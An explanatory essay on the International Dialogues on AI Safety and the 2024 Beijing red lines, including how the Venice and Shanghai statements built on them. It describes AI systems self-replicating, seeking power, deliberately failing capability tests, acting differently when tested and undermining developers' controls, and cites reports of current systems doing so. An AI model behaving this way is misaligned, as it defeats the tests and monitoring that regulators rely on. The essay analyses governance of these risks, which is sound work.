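# The 2024 Beijing red lines and the International Dialogues on AI Safety

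## What are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and what did the first one ask for?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings where senior scientists from China and the West discuss extreme risks from artificial intelligence and sign joint statements about them. The first took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, and the organisers call it IDAIS-Oxford. Meetings in Beijing and Venice followed in 2024, then Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026. The series is best known for the Beijing meeting, where the participants agreed on five "red lines" that no AI system should cross. But the Ditchley Park statement already included the idea of red lines and many of the measures that later meetings worked out in detail.

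Four scientists convened the first meeting. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, heads an AI institute at Tsinghua. According to the institute's report, *Dean Ya-Qin Zhang Jointly Convened the International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), the meeting ran from 18 to 20 October, and more than 20 experts attended besides the conveners. Only some of those experts signed the meeting's joint statement.

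Nineteen people signed the statement, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI published as *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Four of them worked at Chinese institutions: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and HongJiang Zhang of the Beijing Academy of AI. The Chinese group was senior but small, so describing the statement as an agreement between Chinese and Western science could overstate its support among Chinese scientists.

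FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, organised and facilitated the event with Russell's centre and the Ditchley Foundation, as it recounts in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who had helped develop the meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum, which now runs the series. The forum began as a FAR.AI project and is now an independent non-profit, though FAR.AI's chief executive sits on its board, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). IDAIS states that the forum takes no money from corporate AI labs. One known funder is the Packard Foundation, whose grant page *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

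What can a statement of this kind do? It binds no government and no company, and the people who sign it speak for themselves. On the day the Ditchley Park text came out, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) published *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers of such meetings. Heide also signed the statement, so the guide is a fair indication of what at least one of the organisers hoped for. The three expected most of the influence to come from participants talking privately to the institutions they belong to. They saw a more limited use for a public text. Americans may hold back from safety measures because they expect China not to reciprocate, and the Chinese may hold back for the mirror-image reason. A joint statement lets each side see that experts on the other side are worried too. (It does not, of course, show that the other side's government would reciprocate.)

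A public text can also give officials something specific to adopt. The guide's example is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists drew up safety guidelines for genetic engineering. The US National Institutes of Health then took up their recommendations. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* quotes Ya-Qin Zhang, an IDAIS convener, as saying that many governments, including China's, have used the IDAIS statements as references for policy. Zhang is talking about his own series, so this is weak evidence until someone can point to the policies.

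### The Pugwash precedent

Unofficial talks between people from rival states are called track II diplomacy, as distinct from official, or track I, diplomacy. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) classifies IDAIS as track II. The most famous example of track II diplomacy is the Pugwash Conferences on nuclear weapons. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Nathan Gardels, the editor of *Noema* magazine, presents IDAIS as a similar effort for AI.

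In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to meet to discuss the danger of nuclear war. About thirty scientists met in 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, and the Pugwash conferences have continued since. The Norwegian Nobel Committee (1995) divided that year's Peace Prize between the conferences and Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who had done most to run them. Gardels credits the conferences with influencing several treaties, including the partial nuclear test ban and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

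The 1972 treaty is the best case for examining how the influence might have worked, and Rani traces it step by step in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*. American scientists had come to believe that missile defences made nuclear war more likely. If one side built a shield, the other's cheapest response was to build enough warheads to overwhelm it. In a crisis, whoever struck first would only have to defend against a weakened retaliation, which gave both sides a reason to strike first. The Americans put this argument to Soviet colleagues at Pugwash and at smaller meetings that grew out of it. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but became more receptive later that year. Soviet scientists had access to Leonid Brezhnev and the few other leaders who decided the matter, and those leaders agreed to limit each country to two defensive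 sites.

The last step has the weakest support. Rani found very little direct evidence that scientists pressed the case on Soviet leaders, and considers it about equally likely that the leaders had already concluded that missile defence would not work, in which case they gave up almost nothing. If the scientists did change the outcome, they did so when Brezhnev wanted an arms control agreement anyway. *Dialogue Across Divides* (Christiansen and Simonen, 2025), a sympathetic history, credits Pugwash with helping to lay the groundwork for half a dozen treaties, but describes its impact on world politics as "modest". It also calls the notion that scientists can put national allegiance aside a "convenient fiction", useful mainly because it gave people a reason to come together.

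The route from scientists to political leaders may well carry over to AI. Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government than American participants, as Soviet participants did. Such ties limit what participants can say in the room, but they also meant that an argument made at Pugwash could reach the Kremlin. For example, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, which the guide describes as a quasi-government organisation, signed at Ditchley Park.

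The organisers could also learn from Pugwash's funding problems. Its first patron, the businessman Cyrus Eaton, was friendly with Khrushchev and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, writes in its summary of the historical literature that anticommunists used this against the scientists, who struggled to replace Eaton's money when they finally dropped him. Guest and colleagues cite this episode when they advise organisers to seek non-partisan funding.

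The comparison is poor in other respects. Few Chinese scientists took part in Pugwash, so its record is mostly of dealing with the Soviet Union. Pugwash also began when American and Soviet scientists had almost no other way to discuss nuclear policy, whereas the Ditchley Park meeting ended less than two weeks before a government summit on AI that China attended. By 2026 the consultancy Concordia AI had counted 12 unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. With so many channels, it is harder to credit any one of them with a change of policy.

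The US and Chinese governments held talks on AI risk in May 2024 and held no more before Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart them, according to *China US launch AI dialogue* in the newsletter AI Safety in China. Unofficial meetings continued in between. In *From Geneva* (2026), Brookings attributes the survival of its dialogue with Tsinghua to mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

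Perhaps the biggest difference is who holds the technology. Governments owned the missiles, so a government that changed its mind could sign a treaty and stop building them. Private companies build much of the most advanced AI, so even if scientists persuade a government, it must still regulate the companies. Gardels thinks that commercial investment and national security worries have given the momentum to "the most ambitious and least cautious".

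### What the Ditchley Park statement asked for

The organisers released the statement on 31 October 2023, the day before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The two venues have similar names, and Gardels mistakenly places the scientists' first meeting at Bletchley. At the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a declaration on the risks and opportunities of frontier AI (UK government, 2023). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which in October 2023 included OpenAI's GPT-4.

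The scientists were much more specific than the governments about what could go wrong. They warned of misuse because users could easily get round the safety filters of existing systems, which already produced convincing misinformation and might soon be able to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They also saw a "serious risk" that future systems would escape human control altogether, leaving people unable to correct, limit or stop them. They added that even AI systems that do what their designers want could destabilise existing institutions or strip them of power. Given these risks, they believed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades".

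The Center for Human-Compatible AI published the statement in English and Chinese, and the two versions are not quite the same. In the Chinese, AI *will* pose an existential risk in the coming decades, with no "may" about it. There is a difference in the other direction over who should pay for safety. The English text calls AI safety a "global public good", which is an economist's term for something that benefits all countries and that each is tempted to leave others to pay for. The Chinese has a looser phrase, closer to "the common interest of the world". (The Chinese text from Venice, a year later, uses the economist's term.)

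Most of the recommendations concern domestic regulation. The signatories wanted governments to require registration for creating, selling or using any model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and derivatives. The aim was to let governments see risks they were missing. The signatories did not set the level or explain how a regulator could tell whether a model that nobody has trained yet would exceed it. Guest and colleagues mention, as a more speculative possibility, that regulators could try to predict a model's capabilities from information about the planned training run.

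The statement also calls for governments to monitor large data centres. It gives no reason, but the guide does. Training an advanced model takes a great many specialised chips, usually close together, and these are much easier to find than software. If a regulator knows that a company has a large cluster of chips but hasn't applied for permission to train anything, it can check whether the company is training a model without permission.

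Developers of frontier models would then have to submit to independent audits. These would cover information security as well as model safety, because a thief who copies a model has no reason to keep its safeguards in place. Companies would also share their risk assessments with the authorities, along with predictions of how their systems would behave in outside tests and after release. If those predictions kept failing, the authorities would know that the developer did not understand its own system, even if nothing had gone wrong yet.

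At the international level, the scientists were more cautious, asking for "an international coordination process", which commits nobody to a new institution. A newspaper report quoted in the forum post *The actual statement* wrongly said they had called for an international regulatory body. They were bolder about funding, asking leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion. A reader of the post pointed out that the website Managing AI Risks carried almost the same demand, so the figure was not unique to the Ditchley Park meeting.

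### Red lines, but no list

The signatories' most important recommendation for the rest of the series was to define "clear red lines" for AI. A red line is a behaviour or capability that an AI system must never show, whatever the benefit. Regulators treat most risks differently, weighing them against benefits. For example, they may approve a medicine with serious side effects if it saves enough lives.

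The Ditchley Park text then sets out two duties. The first is that once a system crosses a red line, its operators must shut it down immediately, including all copies, and governments should cooperate to make sure that this is possible. This is difficult if the developer has published the model for anyone to download. The registration of open-source copies would help, since nobody can shut down copies without knowing who has them, but it would not help with people who download a model and never register it.

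The second duty is for developers to show "to regulators' satisfaction", before releasing a system, that it will not cross the lines. For the most advanced models, they should also show this during training, because a model can become dangerous before its training is complete. The Chinese text goes further by making this proof a condition of the regulators' approval, which amounts to a licence. Russell took the same view in the press release, arguing that if developers cannot demonstrate safety, "they cannot build or deploy their systems."

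This standard is very demanding, because a model that fails to do something dangerous in a hundred tests may still succeed in the next one. The signatories acknowledged that adequate safety would take "immense research progress" but did not suggest what regulators should accept as proof in the meantime.

The statement also did not name any red lines. A regulator who adopted it in November 2023 would have known what to do with a system that had crossed one, but not how to tell whether a system had. Participants at the Beijing meeting supplied the list a little over four months later.

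## What red lines did the Beijing meeting set, and what did they add?

The second dialogue took place on 10 and 11 March 2024 at the Aman Summer Palace, a hotel in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum, then a project of FAR.AI, hosted it with the Beijing Academy of AI. According to FAR.AI's account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the first day included talks about research agendas and possible regulation and ended with the scientists agreeing on a joint statement. On the second day, they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI.

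It is unclear how much official backing the statement had. FAR.AI reports that the officials were enthusiastic, and the Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify 'red lines' on AI risks* treats their presence as a signal of tacit endorsement. Neither names or quotes an official. If FAR.AI's order of events is right, the scientists had also settled their text before they met the officials. So the meeting shows that the Chinese government was willing to listen, but perhaps not much more.

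IDAIS lists 25 signatories, although the newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 at the time. Twelve of the 25 work at Chinese institutions or companies, and a thirteenth, Fu Ying, is a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs. Only four of the nineteen signatories at Ditchley Park came from Chinese institutions, so the Beijing statement much more plausibly represents senior people on both sides.

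Two of the Chinese signatories, Zhang Peng and Li Hang, worked for large AI developers. Zhang was the head of Zhipu AI, and Li was the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. AI Safety in China considered their signatures notable because neither man had previously expressed major concerns about the risks of frontier AI, but it pointed out that they had not committed their companies to any concrete safety measures. Nobody from a leading Western developer signed.

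Signatories may not have agreed with every sentence. HongJiang Zhang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, signed both the Ditchley Park and Beijing statements, which call for AI developers to spend a third of their research and development budgets on safety. Within weeks of the Beijing meeting, he publicly proposed "at least 10 or 15%". The participants may have agreed more closely on the red lines. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who signed, reported "remarkable agreement" about them, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* (2024).

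Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a Turing Award winner, was the most famous signatory, but he probably did not attend in person. FAR.AI lists him among the attendees, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes his trip to Shanghai in July 2025 as apparently his first visit to China, and Liang (2025), in *Geoffrey Hinton's first China visit*, also calls it his first. FAR.AI seems to use the word "attendees" loosely. Its press release on the Venice meeting, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, also calls Hinton an attendee, although Tobin reported in the New York Times that he joined that meeting remotely. He probably joined the Beijing meeting remotely too, or only signed the text.

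### The five lines

The list appears in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Chinese title translates as "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus" and doesn't mention red lines. The signatories called the list "non-exhaustive" and planned to build on it at later dialogues.

The list of red lines is still short, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who signed the statement, gave a good reason for that in an interview the following week. He thought countries should focus on international "bottom lines" where they have obvious common interests, such as keeping control of AI, much as they have global rules for civil aviation safety. Each country could then deal with the risks of ordinary use itself.

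The replication, cyberattack and deception lines limit what an AI system is able to do. The power-seeking line limits what it actually does, and the weapons line limits how much it helps people develop weapons. A tester can check for an ability before release by asking the system to perform the task in a controlled setting, but it is harder to find out in advance how the system will act.

The first red line is autonomous replication or improvement. The signatories ruled out any system that could "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", which includes creating a new system of similar or greater ability. The wording is strict, because a system that could copy itself would violate the rule even if it never had. It is less clear what counts as being able to. A model may know how to copy its own files but have no access to the servers that hold them. Good computer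 security might be enough if the rule concerns opportunity, but if it concerns know-how, the only remedy is a less capable model.

Read literally, "approval and assistance" requires a human to help as well as to agree. Suppose a company approves a training run and its AI system then does all the work of building a better model. A system that can do this has crossed the line even though the company approved, because no human assisted.

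The power-seeking line is the only one about conduct: "No AI system should take actions to unduly increase its power and influence." A limit on ability would hardly have worked, since almost any system that can send emails and spend money can gain some influence. The line's meaning therefore depends on how "unduly" is interpreted. An AI agent that asks for and gets access to a company's payment system to pay a bill has increased its power, presumably in an acceptable way. If it then uses that access to rent extra computers for itself, most people would object. The statement does not specify where between these cases an increase becomes undue, or who decides.

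The signatories ruled out AI systems that would "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". Testing for this requires a comparison, but the statement specifies neither the user nor the baseline. A chatbot might help a novice enormously compared with working alone, only a little compared with using a search engine, and a state weapons laboratory not at all. The statement also rules out violations of the biological and chemical weapons conventions, which is easier to apply because it borrows from existing law. (The treaties bind states, so the clause presumably concerns helping someone do what the treaties prohibit.) Those conventions cover production and stockpiling as well as design, but they do not cover nuclear weapons. On a literal reading, then, the statement prohibits an AI system from substantially helping someone design a nuclear bomb but allows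 it to help them obtain the uranium, which the signatories can hardly have intended.

The cyberattack line applies to systems able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The word "autonomously" excludes attacks in which a criminal directs the AI system through each step, however much damage results. The losses depend on the victim as much as on the system, because the same intrusion might cost a small shop a few hundred dollars and a hospital many millions. A tester can check whether a system can break into a replica of the hospital's network, but would still have to estimate the damage, and the statement sets no threshold for serious losses.

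Under the last red line, on deception, no system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or how able it is to cross the other four. This does not cover most lies a chatbot might tell its users.

The other four red lines would be nearly impossible to enforce without the one on deception. Suppose a regulator tests whether a model can copy itself, and the model fails. If the model can fail on purpose, the result doesn't show that it lacks the ability. The same goes for the tests on weapons and cyberattacks. A model that can detect when it is being tested could also avoid seeking power until the test is over. The signatories presumably mentioned likelihood as well as ability because a regulator needs to know both what a system can do and what it is likely to do.

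The deception line has the same problem. A system that could consistently fool its regulators could also hide that ability from them, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that it can't fool them. "Consistently" is also a strange threshold, because a system that misleads the regulator only once, in the tests that decide whether its developer may release it, defeats the purpose of the rule.

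### Enforcement, compared with Ditchley Park

The Beijing statement repeats many of the demands that the Center for Human-Compatible AI had published after the first dialogue. Eleven people signed both texts. But the two differ in several ways:

| | Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Beijing, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red lines | Asks for them, names none | Names five |
| Response if a system crosses one | Immediate shutdown, including all copies | None stated |
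| Registration | Models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies | Models and training runs above a compute or capability threshold |
| Audits | Independent auditors examine developers | International auditors examine countries' regulations |
| Penalty for lax countries | None | Loss of access to global markets |
| Burden of proof | On developers, who must satisfy regulators before release and sometimes during training | On developers, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs |
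| Data centres and incidents | Governments monitor data centres and track incidents | No mention |
| International bodies | A "coordination process" | Multilateral institutions with means of enforcement |
| Safety spending | One third of AI research and development | One third of AI research and development |

For registration, the Beijing participants added a threshold based on computing power, or compute. The earlier text used a capability threshold, which was hard to apply to a model before its training. Developers know roughly how much compute they are about to use, so a government can require them to register a training run before it starts. The signatories wanted registration to begin immediately, and hoped it would give governments "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models".

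The boldest addition is a trade penalty. Countries would adopt common requirements against crossing the red lines, and international auditors would check whether each country's regulations met the standard. A country whose regulations fell short would lose access to global markets. Even a government that cared little about the risk would then have a commercial reason to regulate. The penalty might also ease the fear that safety rules only help foreign rivals, since rivals in a country without such rules would lose customers abroad.

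I doubt that this would "effectively" prevent dangerous development, as the signatories claimed.

The audit would cover a country's regulations, but a country can have good regulations and not enforce them. Losing export markets would also matter little to a military or an intelligence agency, because neither depends on exports. The United States and China would each have to be willing to close its market to the other based on an international auditor's findings. The statement doesn't specify whether an offending country would lose access for only its AI products or for all its exports.

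All five lines describe limits on AI systems, but only people and organisations can obey a regulation. Zeng, Guan and colleagues argue for red lines that constrain both advanced AI and the "AI actors" responsible for it. Yi Zeng, the lead author, signed the Beijing statement, which constrains developers by placing the burden of proof on them. A developer would have to "convincingly demonstrate" that its model will not cross the lines, and would fail if the evidence were inconclusive, even if a regulator had not shown that the model was dangerous.

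The Beijing text gives three examples of such evidence, which differ greatly in strength. Rigorous tests show how a system behaved when tested. A quantitative guarantee would limit the probability that the system crosses a red line, and a mathematical proof would rule out a crossing if its assumptions hold in the real world. Because the signatories offered these as alternatives, a developer would probably choose tests, which are the easiest to produce and the most vulnerable to deception.

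The missing shutdown rule is harder to understand. The Beijing statement covers how to stop systems from crossing the lines but has almost nothing on what to do if one does. Registration would give governments some means of stopping a dangerous model, but the text does not require them to use it. The omission is especially serious for the replication line, because a system that can copy itself becomes harder to shut down the longer it runs. The signatories did not withdraw their earlier demand for a shutdown rule, so the two statements can be read together, but a government that adopted only the Beijing text would have no duty to shut down a system that crossed a line.

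### Are the lines too vague to test?

The World Economic Forum (2025) proposes that a good red line should prohibit behaviour that is "well-defined and measurable", and that violations should be obviously unacceptable. The Beijing list does well on the second criterion, since few people want AI systems to help design nerve agents, but badly on measurability, because none of its five lines includes a number, a test or a baseline.

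Some of the criticism comes from the organisers. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) write in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the criteria for meaningful human approval in the red line on self-improvement "remain unclear". Their co-authors include Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, the founders of the Safe AI Forum, who had signed the Beijing statement a year earlier.

Vague rules are also easy to bend. The forum post *AI Red Lines* makes this complaint about the red lines AI companies set for themselves, calling them "weak and/or vague". Without measurable definitions, a company can reinterpret the rule each time it wants to release a more powerful model. The post is not about the Beijing list, but that list's "unduly" and "substantially" would also be easy for a company to reinterpret.

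The signatories had at least partly anticipated the objection. They called for methods to "operationalize these red lines prior to there being a meaningful risk" of a system crossing them. Scientists would first agree on what to prevent and then work out how to test for it. This order is reasonable, because twenty-five people from several countries would have struggled to agree in a day on a dollar figure for "serious financial losses", and any figure might have looked wrong a few years later.

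But the reply succeeds only if somebody does the work in time, and the statement sets no deadline and assigns the work to nobody. The reply is also somewhat circular, because judging whether there is a meaningful risk that a system will cross a line already requires a way to measure how close it is. The Venice participants took up that problem with early-warning thresholds. Progress was slow. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), participants at the 2025 Athens Roundtable were still exploring diplomatic routes to measurable and enforceable thresholds.

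Clymer and colleagues made one of the more detailed attempts, which covered only the improvement line. They came from Western institutions and from Chinese ones such as Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Lab, and they drew on a two-day workshop with 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking. They defined two thresholds and listed what developers should have in place before AI systems reach each one.

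A developer reaches the first threshold when AI agents automate most of its research and engineering. The test is whether it would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. By then, its staff should thoroughly understand how the company trains its systems, tests them and assures their safety. The developer should also be able to detect agents that misuse its computers, for instance by starting training runs without permission. These two recommendations partly explain what meaningful approval would involve. An engineer can explicitly approve a training run that an AI system designed without understanding the run herself, but her approval would then mean little.

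The other threshold concerns AI agents that could rapidly improve themselves, or other systems, until they had catastrophic capabilities. The paper gives each part of this a meaning:

- "Rapidly" means within about a year.
- "Catastrophic" means enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.
- The agents would need no more human help than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give.
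- They would need less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training. (The paper calls this "little compute", which is generous.)

Before this point, developers should be ready to tell their home governments quickly about any potentially catastrophic risks that emerge. They should also have security good enough to stop well-resourced attackers and the AI systems themselves from taking the software. The authors warned that most of these practices take more than two years to prepare.

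The thresholds that Clymer and colleagues propose are far more precise than the Beijing wording, but they are a different kind of rule. Under the Beijing statement, no AI system should be able to improve itself without human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues accept that systems may well become able to do so, and ask developers to be ready. They also describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", so a regulator who adopted them would know much better what to watch for but still wouldn't know when to step in.

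## How did the Venice, Shanghai and London meetings use the red lines?

The Beijing signatories named five things to prevent, but did not say who would check for them or what would count as proof. Participants at the next dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, tried to answer both questions. The Shanghai participants, who met in July 2025, concentrated on deception, which threatens the checks for the other four red lines. The London meeting in April 2026 was about people who use AI to attack others, and its statement does not use the phrase "red line".

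### Venice: from a list to a procedure

The Safe AI Forum hosted the Venice meeting with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* describes the meeting's focus as enforcement mechanisms for the Beijing red lines. Gardels considers the meeting's result the most substantive consensus the dialogues had reached, though he co-founded the Berggruen Institute.

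IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) chiefly demands that frontier developers show their national authorities that their systems will stay behind red lines "such as those" from Beijing. This wording means a country could use a different list, and the signatories thought scientists still had to reach a wider consensus on what the lines should be. They made three proposals.

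The first is a set of agreements on preparing for emergencies. Each country would have an authority able to detect AI incidents on its territory and respond to them. An international body would bring these authorities together and make sure that every country adopts a minimum set of measures, including registration of models, disclosure and "tripwires". The authorities would also report incidents and draw up a global contingency plan for severe ones. The English text never defines a tripwire. The Chinese version, which appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), has a term that means "early-warning trigger point", so a tripwire is probably a result or event that obliges someone to act. (AIR is the institute that Ya-Qin Zhang heads.)

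The signatories wanted these agreements regardless of when advanced AI arrives. This makes agreement easier, because governments can agree on whom to contact even if they disagree about whether dangerous systems are two or twenty years away.

Over time, the international body would also check that countries enforce their own rules. This fixes a weakness in the Beijing text, which called for auditors to examine a country's regulations but not necessarily their enforcement. The Beijing trade penalty remains only as an example of how countries might hold one another to the standard.

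The second proposal is a safety assurance framework, under which a developer would prove that its model stays behind the red lines. It starts with early-warning thresholds, the capability levels at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. A model below these thresholds needs only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them must submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough to train further or deploy.

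In Beijing the signatories had listed tests as one acceptable form of evidence, alongside guarantees and mathematical proofs. In Venice they decided that tests were not enough for the most capable models, because testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding". They wanted a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community, as in other safety-critical engineering. Such an analysis would be hard to produce. Aircraft engineers can estimate how often a part fails from millions of hours of flight, but nobody has a comparable record of how often a new model will try to deceive its developer.

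Outside auditors would have enough access to the developer's staff, systems and records to verify its claims before release. For models above the thresholds, governments "could" also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trains the model further or deploys it. Without this optional requirement, a developer might submit a weak case and proceed anyway. The signatories also suggested that AI engineers should have a personal duty to protect the public, as doctors and lawyers do.

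The checks would continue after release, because a model will interact with users and other AI systems in combinations that nobody tested. Developers or regulators could monitor its behaviour automatically and record incidents in a central database. If someone ran the model in conditions that its safety case didn't cover, automated checks would shut it down. This restores a small part of the Ditchley Park shutdown rule that the Beijing text had left out.

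The third proposal is for research into safety and verification. Verification methods let a state or auditor check a safety claim without trusting whoever makes it. Much of the evidence is secret, and no company wants to hand its model to a rival government's inspectors, so the signatories asked for methods that protect private information. At first these would let a state check a developer's test results and whether the safeguards in its safety case are in place. Later, one state might check another's claims, including its declarations of large training runs. Audits, software logs and mechanisms built into AI chips could each supply part of the evidence.

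In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong also wants scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to work out how to run such checks without exposing trade secrets. But Dong thinks it would be naive to expect verification to remove politics from technology. Even a perfect method could show only that a model does not cross a red line, not whether the line is in the right place.

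### Autonomous replication as an example

The red line on autonomous replication is one example of how this would work. The Venice signatories set no thresholds, so the numbers and skills here are only illustrative.

1. The developer registers its model with the national authority.
2. During training, the developer regularly tests the skills that copying would require. Suppose there are four: paying for a server, getting hold of the model's own files, moving them, and starting a working copy. The authority sets the early-warning threshold at any three of these without human help.
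3. A model with one of the skills needs little further testing. If it has three, the developer tells the authority and prepares a safety case before going on.
4. The safety case might show that the model reliably fails at the fourth skill. Or it might show that the model could copy itself but that the developer's security keeps it away from its own files. Either way, the developer has to estimate the probability that it is wrong.
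5. Auditors check the evidence against the company's records, and independent experts approve or reject the case.
6. After release, automated checks test whether the assumptions still hold. If the safety case assumed that the model never has the password to a rented server, and a customer gives it one, the checks shut the model down.
7. If a copy escapes anyway, the developer reports it. The authority warns its counterparts abroad, and under the contingency plan cloud companies in every country look for the copy.

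The procedure makes the Beijing line much more usable, but regulators would first have to decide whether the line rules out any system that knows how to do the prohibited act, or only one that also has the opportunity. Under the first reading, they would have to reject any safety case that relies on security. The Venice text seems closer to the second, more lenient reading, since it calls for developers to show that their systems "will not cross" the lines and mentions mitigations as part of a safety case. If capable models generally acquire this ability, developers could make a safety case only under the lenient reading.

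The procedure could fail badly in two places. The automated checks run where the developer installed them, so a copy of the model on somebody else's server may run without them. Every later step also depends on the results of the tests done during training. A model that deliberately failed two of the four tasks would stay below the threshold, and its developer would never have to write a safety case.

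### Shanghai: deception as a present problem

The fourth dialogue ran from 22 to 25 July 2025 and focused on this second failure. The Safe AI Forum hosted it with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a paper on preparing for loss of control, cites the resulting text as a statement on "Ensuring Alignment and Human Control of Advanced AI Systems". Most people call the statement the Shanghai Consensus.

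Its most important claim is that some AI systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Capability here is what a system can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. At Ditchley Park the signatories had warned that *future* systems might escape control, and in Venice they had written of loss of control as something that could happen. Concordia AI singles out the change of tense as the main novelty in a text that otherwise repeats much of the earlier statements. (Concordia AI's chief executive signed it, so this is not an outsider's assessment.)

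According to IDAIS, the signatories supported the claim with several examples and case studies of current systems. *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉* (古, 2025), a report on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, describes the evidence as cases of systems deceiving their developers. The signatories inferred from these cases that systems more intelligent than people might one day escape control.

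Developers caught these systems, so the cases show that some models will work against their developers, but not that they can do so undetected. Only detected cases can be counted, so a low number could mean that deception is rare or that the models better at deceiving went undetected.

The evidence also doesn't show that a system had crossed the Beijing line on deception. That line requires a system to mislead people "consistently", and a model that sometimes undermines a safety measure in an experiment falls well short of that. But the signatories no longer had to argue from hypothetical systems, because they could cite cases of a model working against its developer's safeguards. Those cases are much better evidence than a strange remark in a chat, which shows very little. When the Beijing list came out, DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024) had joked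 that it might already be too late for some of the lines, and its example of power-seeking was a Microsoft chatbot that had demanded worship.

One of the signatories' three demands was that developers give assurance of safety through rigorous evaluations, monitoring before and after deployment, and red-teaming, where testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Most of this was already in the Venice statement, but the possibility that models may be deceptive adds a reason to monitor them as well as test them. A model that detects a test might behave well during it and differently in ordinary use, where only monitoring would reveal the difference.

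They also called for global, verifiable red lines on what AI systems must never do, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. On the Beijing list, only the line on power-seeking was about a system's own conduct. Lines on behaviour may be easier for governments to accept, because they don't require anyone to give up a useful model just because it could do harm. But they are harder to enforce before release, so regulators would still need to know what a model is able to do, because showing that it can't cross a line is enough to show that it won't.

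The last demand is for research on safe-by-design AI, meaning systems built to be safe from the start instead of relying on safeguards added afterwards. This matters for deception because if a model can recognise a safeguard and work round it, adding another may not help for long. Developers would not have to prevent such evasion in a model with no tendency to undermine them. Nobody yet knows how to build a highly capable general-purpose system with that property and prove that it has it, so the signatories asked for research rather than a rule.

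Chinese coverage overstated how new the Shanghai text was. Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* called it the first global call for governments and researchers to keep AI under human control, and the Huanqiu report also called it a first. The same group of scientists had been asking governments to prevent a loss of control since 2023.

The signatories include two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated think tank that Concordia AI considers important in setting Chinese AI standards. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the American developer Anthropic, also signed, as he had in Venice, though his signature does not bind the company. Nobody from a leading Western developer had signed in Beijing.

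### London: people who misuse AI

The fifth dialogue was held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. The Safe AI Forum and Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative hosted it, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The previous meeting had dealt with AI systems that escape their developers. In London, the participants discussed criminals and terrorists using systems that follow their users' wishes.

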